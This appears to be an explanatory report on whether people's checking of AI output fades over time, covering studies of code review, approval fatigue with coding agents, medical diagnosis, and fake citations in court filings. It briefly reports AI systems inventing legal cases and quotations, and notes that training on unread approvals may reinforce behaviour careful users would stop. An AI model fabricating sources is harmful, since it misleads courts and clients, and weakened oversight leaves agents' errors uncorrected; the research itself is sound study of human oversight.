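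Passing on an unchecked AI draft works only if the recipient knows that nobody has checked it. Otherwise, each person may rely on the other to do so. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague used AI on work that reached them. Most (63.6%) said that the sender should read and verify the work first, and 18.9% said that senders' shortcuts created work for the recipient. A few accepted rough AI drafts if they were clearly labelled. Others resented labels with a request to verify the content, because they thought the sender should have done that.

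Respondents answered in their own words, so these percentages show what people chose to mention. Many more might have agreed with a point if asked about it directly. Some said the amount of checking should depend on the stakes. One was more comfortable with AI doing the review when little was at risk, which is close to what the model implies.

Resentment from colleagues gives senders a reason to check. About half of the people who received workslop told BetterUp that they saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and nearly a third said they would be less likely to want to work with that person again. A damaged reputation adds to the sender's own loss from a failure. In the worked example with the 95% accurate AI, raising that loss from 6 to just over 8.7 would make the worker start checking. The loss would have to reach about 79 to make them check as thoroughly as the employer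 would like.

Not everyone imposes such a penalty. HR Dive reports that in a survey by Zety, a résumé-building service, 39% of employees called workslop completely unacceptable and corrected, while 31% called it somewhat unacceptable but tolerated. If colleagues quietly put up with poor AI work, or fix it without telling the sender, the sender has little reason to change.

Colleagues can't penalise errors they don't notice. A bloated memo annoys its readers at once, but a wrong figure in a tidy spreadsheet may get past several people before it causes a loss. By then, they may be unable to trace it to the person who could have checked it.

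## Does checking fade as an AI keeps being right?

Researchers have found that people who review AI-written code approve more of it, and comment on it less, as they gain experience. They don't know whether these reviewers check less than they should. The same pattern would appear if the code had improved, or if reviewers had too much of it to read. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker sensibly checks less as the AI gets more accurate, but the model assumes the worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is, while real users have to judge this from experience.

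Psychologists and engineers worried about this decades before chatbots. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A machine that takes over the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise it and step in when it fails. But supervising gives that person little practice at the job, so their skills and their grasp of the situation decline. They are then least prepared to take over when they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on other people's studies rather than a new experiment, argues that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

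Later research described two ways supervision fails. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias means accepting a system's wrong suggestion instead of looking for other evidence. Complacency takes time to develop because it depends on a record of good performance, but people can show automation bias the first time they use a tool. To show that checking has faded, researchers therefore have to observe the same people early and late, since people who miss an AI's errors may have done so from the start.

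### Catching errors when the AI is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

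In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

The second figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the puzzles that people solved without opening the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that people tend to give unaided, so some of those who followed it might have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 31.5% when its advice was wrong and 71.0% when its advice was right. The average of the two is about 51%, so people still solved slightly more puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot.

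Using the chatbot also left people too sure of themselves. Their average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still followed wrong advice more often than not. Because the participants got pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which made the difference. This matters outside the laboratory, where people may have a lot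 to lose from an error but get no feedback about it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people admit ignorance. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model that got them wrong almost every time.

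In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult the AI. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. The AI must therefore have led some people to drop answers they would otherwise have got right, not just to guess when they knew nothing. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 75.9 among people with AI and 29.6 among people without it.

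Small stakes helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less often, and accuracy in the AI groups rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the groups without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this. People with AI did respond to the stakes, though from a very low starting point.

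Both teams had the AI give wrong answers far more often than a current model would on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered most of their film questions correctly. Participants presumably brought trust they had formed elsewhere, where following an AI's answer usually works. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said the puzzles were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full picture of everyday AI use. Both sets of experiments measured how readily people defer to an AI at the outset. They could not show checking fade, because they had only six or seven questions and no long run of correct answers.

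### People who check and still miss the error

Programmers in a more realistic experiment did check the AI's work, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the error. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect, which the test didn't detect. The researchers had told the programmers that the test covered only basic functions.

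The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness explains few of these misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond running the required test. In one task, which was to add up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's own example might not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases the programmers made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand the evidence, and in four they saw the problem but failed to fix it.

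These programmers could truthfully have reported in a survey that they checked the AI's output in more than nine cases out of ten, but 61% of the silent defects still got through. Skill seems to have mattered more than effort. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what programmers did just after seeing the agent get something wrong. If the next task contained a silent defect, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). If one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). This could mean that a single success is enough to make people check less carefully.

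There are good reasons to doubt that a visible failure made programmers more alert and that the effect then wore off. The 9% success rate comes from 11 cases involving only six people. The paper reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 out of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. More importantly, programmers who met the silent defect before the visible failure caught 39%. If the failure had made people more alert and the effect had worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Some tasks were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, but they call the result suggestive.

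In the same experiment, however, programmers got better at catching errors after learning what they had missed. The researchers showed them how their solutions had done after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The programmers made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

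The programmers also knew that nothing depended on their code. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more in high-stakes work, so the study may understate how well programmers check when errors matter.

### Approving more over time

Some users say that repeated success makes them stop checking. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one told them, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." To find out whether this is common, researchers need records of what the same people did over months.

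*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Someone who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents between January and July 2025.

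Each person's reviews were divided into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first group and 42.4% in the last. The share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

These figures compare the two extremes and give more weight to people who did many reviews. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, weighting everyone equally, approval rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for 20%.

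The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The number of AI pull requests a person had already reviewed also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI code was simply improving for everyone. However, reviewers who also gave the agents their tasks might have learned what to ask for, and so received better code as they gained experience.

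Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They reason that people with good grounds for trusting the code would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. This argument is unconvincing because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to object to, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read it just as carefully. Someone with good grounds for trust may also sensibly inspect less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, that the agents received updates during 2025, and that more approval would be rational if the code did improve.

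A follow-up study makes habituation look a little less likely. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments from the same reviews. They expected tired or careless reviewers to write vaguer comments. They measured how varied and how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific pieces of code, and how often they proposed an action or asked a question. None of the four measures declined, and the average comment length stayed between 16 and 20 words throughout.

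Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but the comments seem to have been as specific as before. This doesn't prove that reviewers read the code as carefully, since those who approve without commenting leave no text to analyse. Half of the comments also had no more than 11 words, which leaves little text to measure. Yu, Liu and Zhang did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but in different directions. The researchers describe the rise in approval as real but small. The average change was about a quarter of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the changes varied between reviewers.

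*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI users outside software development, surveying students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The study is too small to settle much, but the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. It also reports declining confidence among participants that they could verify answers to harder problems.

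Only 21, 36 and 23 people answered the three surveys, and some joined or dropped out between surveys, so the changes may reflect who answered. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. They asked people whether they felt able to prove an answer correct, not how often they tried. A user who doubts she can verify an answer might stop checking, or she might ask a colleague.

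### When there is too much to review

Reviewers may also check less because they have less time for each item. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a pull request review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They think the most likely reason is a growing backlog.

The effect of workload is clearer in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the work of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

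People at the company then reviewed a smaller share of the code, and reviewed it less closely:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and a growing workload. Growing indifference seems a poor explanation, because it should have reduced the number of reviews with comments.

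He and colleagues also compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. If reviewers had become careless about AI code in particular, we would expect them to comment on it less. The comparison is limited because the company chose which pull requests to label, and about 90% carried the label by the end.

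Lighter human review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The code may have been good, or the automated reviewers may have caught problems that people used to catch. But a revert only happens when somebody notices a problem, so these figures are weak evidence about errors that nobody noticed. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

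Reviewers of open-source AI projects seem to be under similar pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for automated accounts. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of code is stretching human review. But comments per line can also fall when programmers write longer changes, even if reviewers behave as before.

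Some people in the field describe something closer to disengagement. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thought researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Workload could explain the loss of ability more easily than the loss of will.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents add to the workload by asking for permission. A coding agent may stop before it edits a file or runs a command and wait for the user to click "approve". Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users have to do this so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

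Clicking to approve an agent's request takes a second, but deciding properly takes much longer, because the user has to remember what the agent is trying to do, understand the step it proposes and foresee what could go wrong. Suppose an agent asks for permission 60 times a day and a careful answer takes 30 seconds. The user would spend half an hour a day on requests that are nearly all harmless. Approving them unread saves most of that time and almost never causes trouble, but nothing distinguishes the one request that would delete the wrong folder from the rest.

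*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, distinguishes automation bias from decision fatigue. Reviewers with automation bias trust the system too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Decision fatigue occurs when repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, which can happen even if they think the agent is unreliable.

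Fatigue should also wear off sooner than habituation. A tired user ought to read more carefully after a night's sleep, or when the agent asks less often, while a habituated user would still be clicking through approvals the next morning. Neither source measures how quickly attention falls or recovers, so it isn't known to what extent approval fatigue leads to lasting habits.

Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could also affect the AI. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If they treat an approval given without reading the request as a sign that the agent did well, they may reinforce behaviour that a careful user would have stopped.

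### Telling habituation from justified trust

A run of good results justifies less trust than it may seem to. Reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues had typically done 17 reviews of AI code. Suppose a reviewer had found nothing wrong in all 17. An AI that makes a mistake 16% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 17 correct outputs in a row (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the reviewer couldn't rule out an error rate that high. To rule out an error rate of 1%, she would need about 300 correct outputs in a row.

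This calculation assumes that she notices every mistake. If instead the AI is wrong 16% of the time and she catches 39% of its errors, the rate at which the programmers fixed silent defects, it will appear to be wrong only about 6% of the time. If she responds by checking less, she will notice even fewer errors, and the AI will seem to have improved. She would then trust it too much because she had reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence. Habituation, in which repetition dulls attention, should reduce her checking even if she knew the true error rate.

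The three explanations predict different things, and an experiment could test them by placing known errors in the code at a steady rate:

| Why checking fell | If the workload then drops | If errors keep coming at a steady, known rate |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Checking stays low | Checking settles at a level that suits the error rate |
| Workload | Checking recovers | Checking holds steady as long as the workload does |
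| Habituation | Checking stays low | Checking keeps falling |

More than one explanation may apply to the same person. A reviewer could start skimming because of a backlog, find that nothing bad happens, and keep skimming after the backlog is gone.

Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest that the cleanest test would be to count the defects found after a change goes into use. Such counts would help, but they could also hide a decline in checking. If an AI's errors fell from 10 to 4 per 100 changes while the share that reviewers catch fell from 60% to 40%, the number of errors that get through would drop from 4 to 2.4, even though the reviewers had become worse at finding them. To see both trends, a company would have to record the errors its reviewers catch as well as those they miss, and follow each reviewer over time.

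An experiment could randomly vary how many correct outputs a reviewer sees before each planted error, while keeping the workload constant. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to this, but their study had at most one correct task between a visible failure and a silent defect. A proper test would need runs of dozens or hundreds of correct outputs, on tasks of equal difficulty.

Even then, a falling catch rate would be evidence of habituation only if the stakes stayed the same, because people have good reason to check less when less depends on the result.

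## Do habits from low-stakes use carry over to high-stakes decisions?

People's expectations of an AI's accuracy partly carry over from one task to the next, even when the tasks have little in common. It is much less clear whether careless checking carries over from trivial to serious work. None of the experiments discussed below gave people low-stakes practice with an AI and then tested how they checked it when errors had serious consequences.

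Suppose an office manager has used a chatbot for months to write newsletters, and now asks it to summarise a contract. She could pass on a wrong summary for any of three reasons. She may believe the chatbot is accurate about contracts because it did well on newsletters. She may send the summary unread out of habit, though she would agree, if asked, that contracts need more care. Or she may read the summary closely and still miss the error, because she has let the chatbot do her reading for so long that she has lost the skill.

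Telling a user how often a chatbot gets contracts wrong would correct a mistaken belief about its reliability, but might not break her habit of accepting its summaries unchecked. Making her compare the summary with the contract would interrupt that habit but wouldn't restore a lost skill. Trivial work is also less likely to erode the skills needed for high-stakes decisions than to shape beliefs or habits, because someone who writes newsletters with AI loses practice at writing newsletters, not at reading contracts.

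### Beliefs about accuracy

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to another. In the study, 240 US adults did three tasks of ten items each, in random order: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated the probability that the AI would get the next item right. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

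A belief about the AI that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, depending on the method of analysis. Within each task, people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction after seeing how the AI had done, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence.

Suppose two people use an AI to check grammar and then to plan travel. After checking grammar, one believes the AI is right 80% of the time and the other believes 50%. By the study's estimates, that 30-point gap should shrink to between 9 and 13 points when they start on travel plans, so say they start at 70% and 60%. The AI's true accuracy on travel plans is 60%, so the more trusting person overestimates it by 10 points.

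Suppose she holds her 70% belief as firmly as if she had already seen four travel plans, which count as 2.8 successes. If the first real plan is wrong, Bayes' rule gives 2.8 successes out of 5, or 56%. Someone who updates at half the Bayesian rate would drop only to 63%.

| Her belief about the AI's accuracy | By Bayes' rule | At half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| After one wrong plan | 56% | 63% |
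| After ten plans, six of them right | 63% | 66% |

After ten plans, she still overestimates the AI's accuracy, but only by about 6 points. The effect on her behaviour is also small. Biswas and colleagues found that people let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate. Their estimates imply that believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate would raise the chance of letting it answer from 50% to about 54%. The two people's 30-point disagreement about grammar would therefore change whether the AI or the person answered on about one travel item in 25.

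Some of the apparent carry-over could come from personality, since a trusting person might give high estimates in every task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation predicted a starting belief about 8 points higher. But the AI's accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs, as long as the analysis left out their own estimates from that task. Because the task order was random, personality can't easily explain that result.

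Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they think an ideal user would start afresh with each unrelated task, but that standard seems too strict. A model that is good at one kind of work is often good at others, so someone with no other evidence about the quality of its travel plans has some reason to consider how well it handled grammar. Users go wrong when they give the earlier task too much weight, or keep giving it weight after seeing how the AI does on the new one.

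Carry-over can also make people more careful. A viewer who often sees mangled words in automatic subtitles may come to doubt AI in general and check its medical advice more closely. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. If beliefs are what carry over, low-stakes use is most dangerous when the AI is good at trivial tasks or when people don't notice its errors on them.

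The experiment did not vary the stakes. Participants could not check the AI's answer before accepting it, so their choices show how willing they were to delegate, not how much they would verify. They also saw the right answer every time, which gave them a better chance to correct their beliefs than most users get.

### Whether high stakes make people check better

Lax habits from trivial work would do little harm if people dropped them when a mistake could be serious. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors when they think more depends on the result. Participants examined X-rays of virtual creatures called Blockies and judged whether each had an invented bone disease, which required at least two symptoms. They diagnosed 40 images alone, then the same 40 with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12.

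Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the other group that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate. They also showed more overreliance, misdiagnosing more of the 12 images for which the AI's advice was misleading. Johnson suggests that they were unsure of their own judgment and that pressure led them to defer to the AI, perhaps because doing so let them share the responsibility.

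He also writes that high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates support a milder conclusion. When participants had made a correct diagnosis alone and then received wrong advice, those in the low-stakes group were much more likely to stick with their diagnosis if they took longer. In the high-stakes group, taking longer made almost no difference.

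The low-stakes group had only 24 people and the high-stakes group 28, and each person saw only 12 images with wrong advice. A few unusual participants could have produced the difference in overreliance. The difference also fell just short of statistical significance on a stricter measure that counted only cases where people abandoned a correct diagnosis.

The task was also artificial. Participants had learned about Blockies just before the test, whereas an accountant checking a tax return can draw on years of experience. No real patients were at risk, and the typical participant in both groups rated the task 5 out of 5 for importance, so the story about a deadly disease may not have changed how much people cared. The high-stakes group also had a harder target, and participants who doubted they could reach 90% alone might have relied on the AI for that reason, whatever the size of the bonus.

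The film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues are a little more encouraging, since small stakes made people with AI somewhat more accurate. Neither team moved people from a long period of low-stakes work to high-stakes work. Their results bear on whether stakes alone can undo a lax habit, and suggest that people try harder when there are stakes but don't necessarily catch the errors.

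### Doctors and a failing AI

Medical training should make it easier to recognise wrong advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after learning that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in tests. The researchers made the AI fail in stages. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

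Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first stage and 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, they agreed with it on about 42% of the last ten recordings.

Schlicker and colleagues also tested a common proposal for keeping reviewers independent. A randomly chosen half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not help. In the last stage, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, chance could account for the gap, so the result does not establish that judging first does harm.

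Among participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's classifications, unaided answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, but final answers did. Tiredness or harder recordings therefore can't explain the decline, which happened because participants abandoned correct classifications after seeing the AI's.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the system.

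This is closest to the belief route, except that the belief persisted as the AI changed instead of moving from one task to another. The experiment had no low-stakes phase, so it doesn't test carry-over, but it does show that people can oversee a medical task poorly without months of careless practice on newsletters. If professionals miss an AI's errors in serious work, that alone doesn't show that they learned the habit from trivial work.

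The sample limits how far the result applies to experienced doctors. Final-year students made up 37.5% of the participants and doctors in their early years of training another 40%. Differences in experience did not explain the results, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians. Participants also worked without a patient in front of them or the other information a doctor would normally have. It is also unusual for an AI's accuracy to fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Slower failures may be even harder to notice, though a hospital would have more time to find them.

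### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's worry that people lose skills they no longer practise also applies to doctors who use AI. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, calls this loss "deskilling" and presents it as a concern, not an established result.

A decline in skill would be hard to detect while the AI was working well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

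| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Beginners and experts were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, experts did better than beginners but still got most of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results with a reliable AI might therefore not notice that they were losing the skill to correct its errors.

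The experiment compared people with different amounts of experience and did not follow anyone whose skill declined, so it shows why losing skill would matter but not that AI causes the loss. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lost skill after using AI. Such studies can detect a decline, but they can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same clinics.

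Colonoscopies and mammograms are already high-stakes work. If doctors lose skill by using AI for them, the cause is heavy reliance on AI in those tasks, not good-enough norms for subtitles or memos.

Skill gained or lost in trivial work could still carry over to serious work when both need the same ability. A junior lawyer who always has AI summarise routine leases gets less practice at noticing odd clauses. She may need that practice later for a large merger, where missing one could cost millions instead of the small sum it might cost in a lease. None of these medical studies tested a progression like hers from routine to high-stakes work.

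### People who keep serious tasks separate

Some regular users seem to treat serious tasks differently. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. After a lab session, participants used the app in their daily lives for ten days, submitted 363 interactions and discussed them in interviews.

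Participants mostly used the app for everyday matters. About 93% of interactions took place during leisure activities, and in 85% participants were not in a hurry. Participants said they trusted the app for low-stakes identification, such as recognising food and clothing. For medication, two said they turned to a sighted person rather than risk an error. When reading important text, such as medication labels or medical reports, participants preferred to have a sighted person confirm it or to compare several AI tools.

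Participants also distinguished between serious situations. One would not use the app while walking in the street, because it would distract her from her surroundings. Another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path.

These users had reasons to become careless. The app gave them useful answers about harmless things day after day, and checking an answer often meant finding another person or taking more photographs. By their accounts, they still didn't trust the app with their medication. This suggests that habits don't carry over automatically, and that a clear and familiar danger can be enough to make people check, even when checking is inconvenient.

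Eleven people's descriptions of their own caution are limited evidence, though. Several participants did ask the app for advice about medication, and it referred them to professionals. A few accepted wrong answers about things like microwave controls, where they could not easily verify the text. One newcomer said she had no problem trusting AI, given the results she was seeing. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues did not record whether participants sought help every time they handled medication, and so few interactions were high-stakes that the study could easily have missed occasional lapses.

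In larger surveys, people say they want more accuracy from AI at work than at home, which is consistent with the participants' statements. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues also supports the opposing view, although they emphasise the carry-over. If a 10-point difference in belief shrinks to 3 or 4 points when the task changes, most of it has disappeared before people see the AI attempt the new task.

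Medication is perhaps an easy case, because people know that the wrong pill can be dangerous. They may be less careful when serious work looks like trivial work. Asking an AI to shorten a paragraph feels much the same whether it comes from a newsletter or a safety manual, and a user who doesn't notice the difference in stakes has no reason to change her habits.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are serious documents, but people have repeatedly submitted them with AI errors that a simple search would have revealed. In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). That figure, from November 2026, comes from a public database kept by Damien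 Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the UK, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

Counts like these leave out errors that nobody caught. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) explains that Charlotin's database covers court decisions rather than all filings. A fake case that the judge misses therefore never enters it.

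Lists of AI failures can also include cases where nobody has established that AI was responsible. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) gives the example of State v. Smith, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The court found two non-existent cases cited in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted not checking enough but denied using generative AI to write that section of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations had come from. The company Axis Intelligence still listed the case in its AI incident tracker. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, but the case is weak evidence about AI habits.

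Even a perfect count would not show why people failed to check. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Many of them may never have known how to look up a case, and so would have had no such skill to lose. Some may have first used a chatbot because they were in legal trouble, and so would have had no low-stakes habit to carry over.

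Cases involving lawyers are more informative because lawyers know how to check a citation and have a duty to do so, but these cases usually still have several possible explanations. A blog post by guestposter (2026), *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. The prosecutor may have trusted the answer because AI had worked well for her on small matters, or equally because it appeared among search results, which people were relying on long before chatbots.

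Ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain another lawyer's errors. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. His filing nevertheless contained made-up quotations attributed to real cases. When he learned of this, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

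Someone in his position presumably knew that AI can invent quotations, so a general belief in its accuracy seems a poor explanation. A habit of not checking fits better, but so does a rush to meet a deadline. The case also doesn't show how he used AI for unimportant work.

The published cases also leave out people who used AI without trouble. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. When use is that common, thousands of bad filings could come from a very small share of users, and the number could rise simply because more people use AI.

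To learn whether casual use leads to careless filings, researchers would have to compare lawyers who use AI heavily for trivial work with similar lawyers who don't, and include those who have never filed a fake citation. Even then, any difference might exist because careless people are more attracted to AI.

### How an experiment could test carry-over

Random assignment would deal with that problem. Researchers could give several hundred office workers the same AI for a month of trivial tasks, such as writing event notices and summarising newsletters. The AI would nearly always be right. Half of the workers, chosen at random, would lose a little money for every error they passed on, which would give them a reason to keep checking. The other half would receive identical outputs but face no penalty, so they could sensibly stop checking.

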